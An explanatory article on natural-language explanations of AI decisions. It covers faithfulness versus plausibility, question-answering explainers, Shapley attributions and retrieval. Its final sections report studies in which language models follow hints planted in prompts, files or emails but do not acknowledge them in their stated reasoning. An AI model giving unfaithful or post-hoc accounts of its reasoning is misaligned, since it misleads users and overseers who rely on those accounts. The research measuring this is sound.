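# Explaining AI decisions in words through question answering and semantic retrieval

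## What makes a text an explanation of a model's decision?

An explanation of an AI system's decision is an account, in ordinary language, of why the system produced one output and not another. Lenders, hospitals and courts use systems that compute with millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers. Software can write an explanation by answering questions about the decision, or find one by searching a collection for existing text that seems to fit.

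Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a language model, which takes each form as text and outputs "approve" or "refuse". We call the model whose decision needs explaining the target model. A woman applies for a loan. Repayments on her existing debts take 43 percent of her income, and a clerk has typed her year of birth as 1899 instead of 1989. The model outputs "refuse". The bank might give her any of four different texts as the explanation.

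- The bank asks the model for its reason, and it writes: "Your debts are too high for your income." This is a self-explanation. The model produced it by continuing a piece of text that contained the form, the refusal and the question "why?".
- A separate program submits the form again and again with one entry changed each time, and reports: "With 1989 as the year of birth and nothing else changed, the model approves the loan." Its material is pairs of inputs and outputs. Such a program may also boil its results down to attribution scores, numbers for how much each entry contributed to the output.
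- A second language model takes in numbers from inside the target model, recorded while it processed the form, and writes: "The applicant is extremely old." A model that does this is a verbalizer.
- A search program goes through the bank's files and returns a line of lending policy, "Repayments may not exceed 40 percent of income", or the record of an earlier applicant with a similar form. Somebody wrote that text before the woman applied, for another purpose.

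All four texts are readable English, and an applicant who received only one would have no obvious way to tell whether it was the right one.

### Where the words come from

The target model is a neural network, which turns one list of numbers into another through a series of stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers set during training, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer and one position (roughly, one word of the input) as it processes the input. In a large model, each activation contains thousands of numbers. A verbalizer has to translate these into words such as "extremely old", and the translation can be wrong.

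A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by repeatedly predicting a piece and adding it to the text. When a model is asked why it made a decision, its self-explanation therefore comes from a new computation that runs after the decision. That computation can use activations left over from the decision, but training on likely continuations rewards reasons that sound likely. Only experiments can show whether a reason also matches what influenced the decision.

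Search programs rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image in such a way that similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b with n numbers each,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²).

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. For example, with two numbers per list, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

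Semantic retrieval computes the embedding of a query, compares it with the embedding of every item in a collection, and returns the closest items. If the query is the woman's form, a policy line about repayments and income will probably score high because much of the form is about both. The score measures how similar the two texts are. It doesn't depend on anything the target model computed, unless someone builds the query from that model's activations.

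Question answering is the task of answering questions asked in ordinary language. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches for passages and places them in a language model's input with the question. The model then writes an answer, often with citations. Although the model processes the passages, it may reach its answer another way and attach a citation afterwards, which is known as post-rationalization. A citation is therefore faithful only if the answer depended on the cited passage.

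### Faithful, plausible, correct

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that earlier work on explaining language systems had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Evaluating retrieved text requires a third property, factual correctness, which is not one of their categories. A text is factually correct if its statements about the world are true, regardless of whether or how the model used them.

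The mistyped form shows how much these can differ. Because the example is invented, we can stipulate that the model refused because the year of birth was entered as 1899. It would have accepted the form with the same debts and a normal year of birth.

The sentence "The model refused because the applicant is 127 years old" is more or less faithful, since the model worked from that age. But it is false, because she is 37, and no applicant would believe it. The wording "because the form gives 1899 as her year of birth" would be both faithful and correct, but a verbalizer may well describe the applicant as the model represents her, without indicating whether that description is right. "The model refused because she missed three payments last year" is plausible but neither correct nor faithful, since she missed none and the form mentions none. A made-up specific of this kind is called a confabulation.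 "The bank answers applications within five working days" is correct, but it is not a plausible reason for a refusal and it had no influence on the output.

A correct and convincing text is worrying if it doesn't give the model's reason for its decision. "Her repayments take 43 percent of her income and the bank's limit is 40" is an example, because the model refused her over a typing error in her application. She could spend a year paying down her debts, apply again with the same error, and be refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

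Common methods tend to produce explanations that sound plausible but may not reflect how the model reached its decision. A text generator trained on human-written explanations learns what explanations look like, but as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, nothing in that training guarantees faithfulness. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tendency in explanations that users get by prompting a language model, which can oversimplify or misrepresent the model's internal process.

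### Checking without an answer key

Anyone with the bank's files can check whether a text is correct, and a survey of readers can show whether it is plausible. Faithfulness is harder to check because there is usually nothing to compare the text with. Except in invented cases, nobody knows the true reason for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because a person who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not have needed one.

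They also reject usefulness as a substitute. Their example is a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they trust the model at the right times and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reasoned.

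One can treat an explanation as a prediction and test it with an intervention, which changes an input or an internal state to see whether the output changes as predicted. If the year of birth caused the refusal, for example, correcting it should produce an approval, and if the debts caused it, halving them should. For text, the standard intervention is erasure, which means deleting the words that the explanation marks as most important to see whether the decision changes, or deleting the least important ones to see whether it stays the same. Two measures quantify the result. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the important words are deleted, and sufficiency is how far those words support the output by themselves. Another test gives people the input and the explanation, but not the model, and asks them to guess the decision.

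Each test relies on an assumption. For erasure, the assumption is that parts of the input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg report as common practice without endorsing it. If the debts in the loan case had also been enough for a refusal on their own, neither correcting the year of birth nor halving the debts would by itself change the decision, so a faithful explanation that named either one would fail the test. Other tests rely on the assumption that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is judged unfaithful. But the two models might reach the same predictions through different reasoning.

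Researchers can also create a model for which they know the correct explanation, by training it to follow a rule they choose. For example, they could train a loan model to refuse everyone from one fictitious town, confirm that it does, and then score an explanation method by how often it mentions the town. However, a planted rule may be simpler than the rules a model learns on its own, or be represented differently in its activations, so a method that finds planted rules could still miss the others.

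Perfect faithfulness is probably the wrong standard. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

### Explaining as answering a question

The discussion so far has treated an explanation as a claim about causes. Some philosophers start instead with explaining as something one person does for another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes the best-known version of this view, which Peter Achinstein published in 1983. On his account, to explain something is to answer a question about it with the intention of making it understandable, by bringing the listener to know that the answer is correct. The question can begin with "who", "what", "when"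 or "where" as well as "why". The intention matters because the same words can also be used for other purposes. Wesley Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1990) retells Achinstein's example of a doctor who explains a patient's malaise by saying "He drank too much last night." The patient's wife can use the same sentence to criticise him without explaining anything.

Whether an answer is useful also depends on who is asking. Someone who asks why the lights went out usually wants to get them back on, so an answer based on Maxwell's equations wouldn't help. The loan applicant wants to know what to change, while an auditor may want to know whether the model uses age at all. A true sentence that helps the auditor may therefore be useless to the applicant. Achinstein argues in *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* that calling an explanation "good" is always pragmatic in a strong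 sense.

This is a sensible account of why people ask and what satisfies them, but it offers much less on truth. For Achinstein, an explainer has to believe that the answer is correct, and someone understands why Nero fiddled if they know that "he was happy" is the correct answer. Salmon objects that this begs the question of how the happiness and the fiddling must be related for the answer to be correct. It isn't enough for the statements to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an old counterexample of Salmon's: Butch is a man who takes birth control pills, no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and therefore Butch has not become pregnant. Every line is true and the logic is sound, but the pills aren't the reason Butch isn't pregnant. Likewise, the bank's policy on repayments had nothing to do with the refusal.

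Gaszczyk, in *Helping others to understand*, reads Achinstein as requiring explanations to be true and finds this too strict, because experts explain things to children with simplifications they believe to be false, and the children still understand something. That argument seems fair for a lesson on evolution but applies poorly to the loan. Leaving out how the model weighs a year of birth does the applicant no harm, but if the explanation names her debts instead of her year of birth, she will try to fix the wrong thing.

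Sovrano and Vitali (2022), in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, turned Achinstein's idea into software. They thought his notion of intention was too abstract to program, so they replaced it with answering questions that the user probably has but has not asked. They tested this with more than 60 people on two systems, one for credit approval and one for predicting heart disease. One interface showed all the information at once, another answered only "how" and "why", and a third covered many more implicit questions and let users type their own. Effectiveness improved significantly as the interfaces answered more questions. This is good evidence for the question-and-answer format but, by the argument about highlighted commas, it does not show whether the answers were faithful.

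### How far people's own reasons can be trusted

A model's explanations of itself get much of their credibility from our habit of believing people who explain themselves. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave reasons to doubt people's explanations. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

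Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people fall back on general ideas about likely causes to explain their own behavior. In another of their experiments, students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run*, some with a description of a messy crib and some without it. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without it predicted nearly the same pattern, so the readers' reports contained little that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

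Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that position may have been only one cause among several. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects on philosophical grounds that position is a cause of the decision process and not part of it, so failing to report it is weak evidence about introspection. That may be right, but an applicant who asks why a model refused a loan wants to know the cause.

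Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be right. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Raters who did not know which reasons went with swapped faces found those reasons just as detailed, emotional and confident as the genuine ones. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had. The experimenters called the effect choice blindness.

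The name "choice blindness" may be too strong. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a screen with colour photographs, tracked pupil size, and asked afterwards which pictures had been swapped. The 41 participants spoke up about 56 percent of the swaps, and the share rose to 92 percent when swaps they identified only afterwards were included. Their pupils widened even at swaps they let pass, so most participants had noticed. Ten never spoke up, and eight of those ten said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them, mostly because they thought the swaps were part of the experiment. These results somewhat restore confidence in human self-knowledge, but they don't make the reasons people give better evidence of why they chose. Someone can have the right information and still give a fluent reason that isn't based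 on it, because the situation seems to call for one.

People do much better in some settings. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then state how much each attribute had mattered. The stated weights correlated with the actual weights, worked out from the choices, at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, found an average correlation of only 0.39, though it computed correlations by attribute rather than by person. The accuracy of self-reports evidently varies a lot with the task, and in both papers, measuring it required comparing the reports with actual choices.

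Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, showed them all of another person's choices, and paid them for accurately describing how that person had decided. The observers were less accurate than the people themselves, which suggests that the self-reports drew on something the choices alone did not reveal. The same comparison is possible for a model. Privileged information is information available from a model's internal state but not from its input text or from prompting it. If an outsider with only the form and the refusal can write the same explanation, there is no reason to think that any of it came from the model's internal state.

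## How can a program answer questions about another model's prediction?

A program can answer many questions about a model without looking inside it, by changing the input and comparing the outputs. It is harder to work out which experiment a question calls for and to report the result accurately in words. A program that does this in a chat is called a conversational explainer. It recognises the type of question, picks an operation that can answer it, runs the operation on the target model, and puts the result into words.

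### What people ask

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) presents a bank of questions that people ask about AI systems, with nine types derived from what existing explanation methods can answer. Three types concern the training data, the output and the system's performance. The others are "how" (the system's general logic), "why", "why not", "what if", "how to be that" (what would have to change for a different prediction) and "how to still be this" (what could change without changing the prediction).

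They then interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM and collected 170 user questions. The nine types covered 124 of them. The interviews also showed why people ask. Users of one designer's tool, which predicts late deliveries, wanted to know the reason for a delay because it determined what they did next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem.

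*From Black Boxes to Conversations* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2022) identifies where a program could get the answer to each of the 73 questions in the finished bank. Only 23 need an explanation method. The other 50 need a stored fact (such as how much data the system learned from), a run of the model on a new input, or information from outside the system.

For "why" questions, they chose SHAP, a widely used method that computes attribution scores. For "why this and not that?", they chose to search for a counterfactual, a similar input that gets the other prediction. For a few questions, such as "What are the top rules it uses?", they found no method that met their criteria.

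### From a question to an operation

Nguyen and colleagues' agent matches each user question to one in the question bank. It first replaces the names of features and outcomes with placeholders, so that a question about changing occupation looks the same as a question about changing savings. It then computes an embedding of the question, and a small neural network picks the best match from the bank. If the network gives that match a probability below 0.5, the agent asks the user to rephrase.

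This picked the right question 72 percent of the time over the whole bank and 85 percent of the time over the 23 questions that need an explanation method. Simply choosing the bank question with the highest cosine similarity did almost as well, at 72 and 83 percent. These figures may overstate the agent's accuracy, because the test questions were mostly paraphrases written by the language model GPT-3, and real users' questions are probably messier. The agent was not tested in a user study.

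A fixed list can't cover questions that combine several requests. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) therefore translates each question into a short program. Suppose a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen if their body mass index rose by 10. TalkToModel's language model turns this into a chain of operations that selects the patients over 30, runs the diabetes model, adds 10 to each patient's body mass index, and runs the diabetes model again. Ordinary code runs the chain, and templates turn the results into sentences. In the published example, the share of these patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2 to 69.9 percent.

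The translation from question to program is often wrong. Slack and colleagues had crowd workers reword questions about three datasets and counted how often the best model produced exactly the right program. It did so for 63.5 percent of questions on German credit data, 66.4 percent on data about reoffending and 76.8 percent on diabetes. For combinations of operations absent from its training data, the figures fell to 44.6, 24.1 and 51.2 percent. The test is strict, since two different programs can give the same answer, but these results don't seem to show "a high degree of accuracy", as the paper claims.

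TalkToModel blocks any translation that isn't a valid program, so the program always runs, even when the translation is wrong. The user then gets a correct answer to a different question, which is hard to notice. The reply templates help somewhat by restating what the program did. If someone asks about women over 30 and the reply begins "For data with age greater than 30", they can see that the program didn't filter for women.

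Recent systems use a general-purpose language model to interpret the user's question. In *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives descriptions of 11 functions based on the question bank. It outputs a function's name and arguments, ordinary code runs the function, and the model writes a reply from the result. A fairly small model (8 billion parameters) with no special training on questions about explanations chose the right function for 86 percent of 462 isolated questions. It did better in two tests with long conversations, at 92.5 and 96 percent, but those tests had only 40 and 31 questions.

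### Working out a Shapley value

Suppose the program has correctly recognised a "why" question and now needs attribution scores. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the entries on the form and the winnings are the model's score. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the score when the model has only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

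φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of features that leaves out i.

The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i when all the features are added one at a time in random order. The second bracket is the change in the score from adding i to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score from adding i, taken over every possible order.

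For example, a lending model might use only income and debt, and approve anyone who scores at least 0.5. For one applicant, the score is 0.5 with neither feature, 0.7 with income alone, 0.2 with debt alone and 0.3 with both. Either income or debt can be added first, so there are two possible orders.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
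| Debt first | 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Average | +0.15 | −0.35 |

The two averages add up to −0.20, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.3 and the starting score of 0.5. Shapley values always add up this way, whatever the model.

The number of calculations grows quickly, because n features form 2ⁿ sets. Two features need four scores, but a form with 23 entries needs about 8.4 million. Programs therefore usually estimate the average from a sample. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) uses sampling for the same reason to score how much each software tool contributed to an AI agent's response.

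A template can now answer "Why was I refused?" For example, it might answer with "The model gave your application a score of 0.30, and approval requires 0.50. Your debt lowered the score by 0.35 and your income raised it by 0.15, compared with an application whose income and debt are unknown." The last clause is clumsy, but the applicant needs it to know what the two changes are measured from.

She will probably ask next what she has to change. The attribution scores don't contain the answer, so the program has to search for a level of debt at which the score reaches 0.5. This kind of search can return an answer that is true but useless. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a model predicts that a 39-year-old state employee earns no more than $50,000 a year. The agent says the prediction would change if he were at least 66.3 years old and worked for his own company. When the user objects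 that this is hard and asks about changing only his occupation, the agent suggests tech support.

### When the scores mislead

A neural network can't leave an input blank, so a program has to fill in a value for debt to calculate "the score without debt". Usually it fills in debts from other applicants and averages the resulting scores. Suppose a second program fills in zero debt instead, and gets 0.6 with neither feature and 0.9 with income alone. The scores with debt alone and with both features stay at 0.2 and 0.3. Income now gets +0.20 and debt −0.50. Both programs correctly explain the same model's score for the same applicant, but they compare her with different people. Filling in values can also create applications that nobody would submit, such as one with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage, and the model's behaviour on those may have little to do with how it treats real applicants.

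Attribution scores are also a poor guide when either of two causes would have been enough for a refusal. Suppose again that the woman's debts and her mistyped year of birth would each have led to one. The score is 1 with neither feature and 0 with either or both, so each feature gets a Shapley value of −0.5. If the bank tells her that her debts account for half of the lost score, she will expect to gain something by paying them off, but her score would stay at 0 until somebody also corrected the year.

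Different attribution methods can also disagree about the same prediction. LIME, for instance, fits a simple linear model to the target model's behaviour near one input and reports the coefficients. TalkToModel runs SHAP and several versions of LIME and keeps whichever does best on an intervention test. If f is the target model, x the input and m a list with a 1 for each feature under test and a 0 for every other, the test computes

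Fudge(f, x, m) = (1/N) Σ |f(x) − f(x + εₖ ⊙ m)|, summed over k = 1 to N.

Each εₖ is a list of small random numbers, and multiplying it by m entry by entry (⊙) restricts the noise to the features under test. The result is how far the prediction moves on average over N = 10,000 tries. TalkToModel computes this for a method's top-ranked feature, then for its top two, and so on up to half of the features, and adds up the results. It picks the method with the largest total, because disturbing the features that matter should move the prediction most.

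This is a sensible way to choose between two candidates, but it doesn't show that the better one is good. It can also miss one cause of a refusal when another is enough on its own.

### When the sentence misstates the numbers

Templates copy numbers faithfully, but their wording is stiff, and someone has to write one for every kind of result. In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei instead trained language models to write the text. To get training data, they asked eight computer science experts to describe charts of attribution scores. The experts wrote 700 texts with the charts in view, but about a third failed a check for accuracy and completeness. The remaining 469 became the TEXEN dataset.

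Burton and colleagues then checked the output of eight versions of the language model BART on 30 test cases, sentence by sentence. The best version made an error in 25 percent of its sentences and the worst in 42 percent. The best version did fairly well on simple statements, with errors in 9 percent of sentences about the predicted probability and 14 percent of those naming the top features. But it was wrong in 53 percent of sentences with phrases like "all the remaining features", which require the model to keep track of what it has already mentioned.

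Some errors reversed the meaning. For example, one target model classed a house as "Basic" rather than "Luxury". The generated text listed the yard among the features that pushed strongly towards "Basic", when it actually pushed towards "Luxury" according to the expert's text.

Newer models than BART write much better, but they still make mistakes. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared language models that turn SHAP scores into text. The two most expensive models were the most faithful to the scores, while two small ones got the direction of a feature's effect right only 71 to 76 percent of the time.

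Directions were least accurate on German credit data, where three entries sound bad for an applicant but raised the score: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". These accounted for 43 percent of the direction errors on that dataset. On a set of personnel records, one small model changed the facts. It wrote that employees with outside job offers had received few, because that was a more plausible explanation for an unfavourable decision.

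Mistakes like these are worse than random ones because they make the text more plausible as well as less faithful. They bring it closer to what a reader already expects, so checking it against common sense will reassure the reader.

*ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports that ChatGPT often wrote inaccurate or misleading summaries when given only raw SHAP output, so its software also supplies context. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model writes an explanation from a table of scores, then revises it after feedback on its coherence and its faithfulness to the table. Nguyen and colleagues tested SimXAI by comparing 71 answers with the output of the functions and found that 91 to 94 percent preserved it.

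This kind of checking is feasible because the table shows what the sentence should say. Comparing the two can't reveal whether the program misread the question or whether the scores misdescribe the model, and Nguyen and colleagues state explicitly that they measured only whether the reply matched the tool's output.

### What users take away

People find answers more easily by asking for them. Slack and colleagues asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 people trained in machine learning to answer ten questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a popular point-and-click dashboard. Of the questions they completed, the healthcare workers got 91.8 percent right with TalkToModel and 66.1 percent with the dashboard, while the machine learning group got 100 percent and 62.5 percent. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.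 Only about half of the machine learning group said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, and one said they would almost always rather look at the data.

TalkToModel did much worse when it was the older system in the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues had 30 lay people use it in its original form and with SimXAI in place of its parser and templates. Participants answered 59.0 percent of questions correctly with the original and 92.1 percent with SimXAI. The researchers deliberately included some questions that required several turns of conversation, which TalkToModel handles poorly. In each study, the developers of the winning system chose the questions.

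Neither study tested whether the explanations were faithful to the target model. Participants could find the answers to SimXAI's questions in the tool's output. One question in the TalkToModel study was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient, and a participant who repeated the attribution method's output would be marked correct even if that output was wrong.

Readers can also draw a false conclusion from a correct answer. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. Four of them thought a feature's attribution score showed which way to change the feature's value. One reasoned that features with negative scores must have had low values and needed to go up, which would mean that our applicant, whose debt scored −0.35, should borrow more.

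Further explanations, on a dashboard or in a chat, often failed to correct such ideas because nobody had told people that the original explanation couldn't support their conclusion. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chat program that first tells users this and explains why, then runs the operation that answers their question. In an online study with 316 participants, the program significantly improved people's ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation doesn't support.

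### Answers from documentation

The software that Sovrano and Vitali based on Achinstein's account finds most of its answers in existing text. They collected 58 web pages for a credit approval system, mostly from a site about credit scores, and 103 pages for a heart disease predictor, mostly from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The software splits the pages into short statements about concepts such as "cholesterol" and computes an embedding for each statement together with its surrounding paragraph. When a user types a question, it returns the passages whose embeddings best match the question. It also prepares answers to questions the user hasn't asked, such as what cholesterol is and why it matters, and shows them when the user clicks on the word.

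In their user study, 68 students tried the credit system and 55 the heart disease predictor. Participants scored higher on a quiz with the full question-answering interface than with the one that showed everything at once (p = 0.009 for credit and 0.03 for heart disease). This evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of participants, because the main analysis used only people with middling scores on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking, and only the credit result remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

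The heart disease quiz also shows that retrieval can't explain an individual prediction. Three of its 18 questions were about the prediction for one patient, such as which factors had put him at medium risk. Typing these into the question box produced no correct answers. Participants could find the answers on the opening screen, which displayed the prediction and SHAP scores that the software had computed by analysing the model. The other 15 questions were about topics such as the symptoms of high blood pressure, which the web pages covered well.

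Better search can't find an explanation of what the model did with a patient's data in pages written before that data existed. Two patients with different data who ask the same question get the same passage. Documentation can explain a single decision if it states the exact rule the system follows, because the reader can then apply the rule to her own case. Nobody has written down such a rule for a neural network. Its documentation describes what data it learned from, how often it is right and what its inputs mean, which is enough to answer many of the questions in the bank but not "Why was I refused?"

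## When a model is asked for its reasons, do they match what moved its answer?

The loan applicant can also put her question to the model that refused her. The self-explanation it writes needs no extra software, and it is the kind of explanation most people meet, because anyone who uses a chatbot can ask for one. (A citation that a model attaches to its own answer is a self-explanation too.)

### Before the answer or after it

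A model can write its reasons before or after its answer. Let x be the application form, y the answer and e the explanation. A model that answers first picks y according to the probabilities P(y | x), which it computes from the form alone, and then writes e according to P(e | x, y). The explanation can't have influenced the answer, because the answer was already fixed. A model that explains first writes e according to P(e | x) and then picks y according to P(y | x, e). Researchers call this kind of explanation a chain of thought. It can influence the answer because the model computes the answer from both the form and the explanation. Many current models write a long chain of thought, then an answer, then a short explanation for the user.

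A chain of thought may also have no effect on the answer. The form is still part of the input, and the model can get from the form to the answer directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes this as a shortcut around the written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for such cases by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and making the model answer at that point. If it gives the same answer after one sentence as after all ten, the other nine probably had no effect. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, call reasoning post hoc if it only justifies an answer that was already determined. Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. The loan model might be bound to refuse once it has processed the year of birth, and then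 give that as its reason.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task well. A model that can't multiply two long numbers in one go has to write down intermediate results and use them, but it can refuse a loan without writing out any steps.

Whether an answer is correct reveals little about whether the reasoning was faithful. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much each step depended on earlier text that it doesn't logically follow from. On mathematical problems and questions that combine several facts, more of this hidden dependence was associated with lower model confidence in the answer, but had no consistent link with correctness.

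### Learning to explain from people

Two collections of human-written explanations from 2018 shaped the early research. In e-SNLI, by Camburu and colleagues, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and people wrote a reason for each correct label. VQA-X, by Park and colleagues, similarly contains human-written reasons for answers to questions about images.

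A model trained on such data learns to make the human explanation as probable as possible. If the human wrote the words e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, training reduces

−Σ log P(eₜ | x, y, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to n.

No term in this formula refers to how the network arrived at y. Suppose a model labels a pair "contradiction" only because the second sentence contains the word "nobody", while the human explained that a man can't play the violin while asleep. The model gets the best possible score for repeating the human's explanation and a worse one for mentioning "nobody". Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a label can have several valid justifications, and that a model may have relied on a chance pattern in the data instead of any of them.

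The human explanations are also easy to imitate. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) reports that templates such as "X is the same as Y" cover 97.4 percent of those in the e-SNLI training set. Chatbots learn from far more varied text, and often from people's ratings of their answers, but raters can judge only whether an explanation is convincing, not whether it matches what moved the answer.

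### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons match what moved its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added a hint to multiple-choice questions, for example by making "(A)" the correct answer in every worked example. If the hint changes the model's answer to the one it favours, the model's reasons should mention the hint. The models often followed such hints without mentioning them.

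In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on models that write long chains of thought. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

Such rates depend on which changes the researcher attributes to the hint. Suppose she asks a model 200 questions, and adding a hint moves 80 answers to the hinted option. The explanations for 20 of those 80 answers mention the hint, a rate of 20/80 = 25 percent. But models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers would have changed anyway. As a control, she asks all 200 questions again without the hint, and 8 answers move to the hinted option. The hint therefore caused only about 72 of the 80 changes. If all 20 mentions belong to those 72, the rate rises to 20/72 = 28 percent.

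However, the control doesn't show which 8 changes were accidental. A model can mention a hint that had no effect on it, and if all 8 accidental changes came with a mention, the rate would be 12/72, or 17 percent. The correction also matters more for weak hints. With 20 changes, 8 of them accidental, and 5 mentions, it could raise the rate from 25 to 42 percent.

Test design can make it rarer for a model's answer to match the hint by accident. *CRoS* (2026) describes a version with open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give one particular wrong answer by chance. This version includes only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint.

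In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and Chen and colleagues' six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent, nearly double Chen and colleagues' figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so the number of switches that happened by chance is unknown.

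The results also depend heavily on how the explanations are judged. Young's main judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, and its overall rate was 82.6 percent. For hints that gave a professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9 percent with the main judge and 97.3 percent with the second procedure. Much of this gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor, works through the problem, and reaches the professor's answer without saying that the opinion mattered. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one procedure and seventh by the other, so I would put little weight on any ranking of models by this test.

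Young also searched the chains of thought and the final replies separately for words related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5 percent of the chains but only 28.6 percent of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A user who sees only the reply may get a much less complete account than a developer who can read the chain of thought.

### Hints in files and emails

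Models that work as agents also read files, emails and search results, and a hint can reach them that way. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested this on 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Their hints are details about the user. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the input shows whether the user is liberal or conservative. This information appears in either the user's message or a tool's output. In both places, it is either stated outright in a summary or left for the model to infer from raw material such as emails.

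A second language model judged whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Mentioning the user's politics alone was not enough. As a control, each model also answered every scenario without the hint, and Gema and colleagues kept only the cases where the control answer took no firm position.

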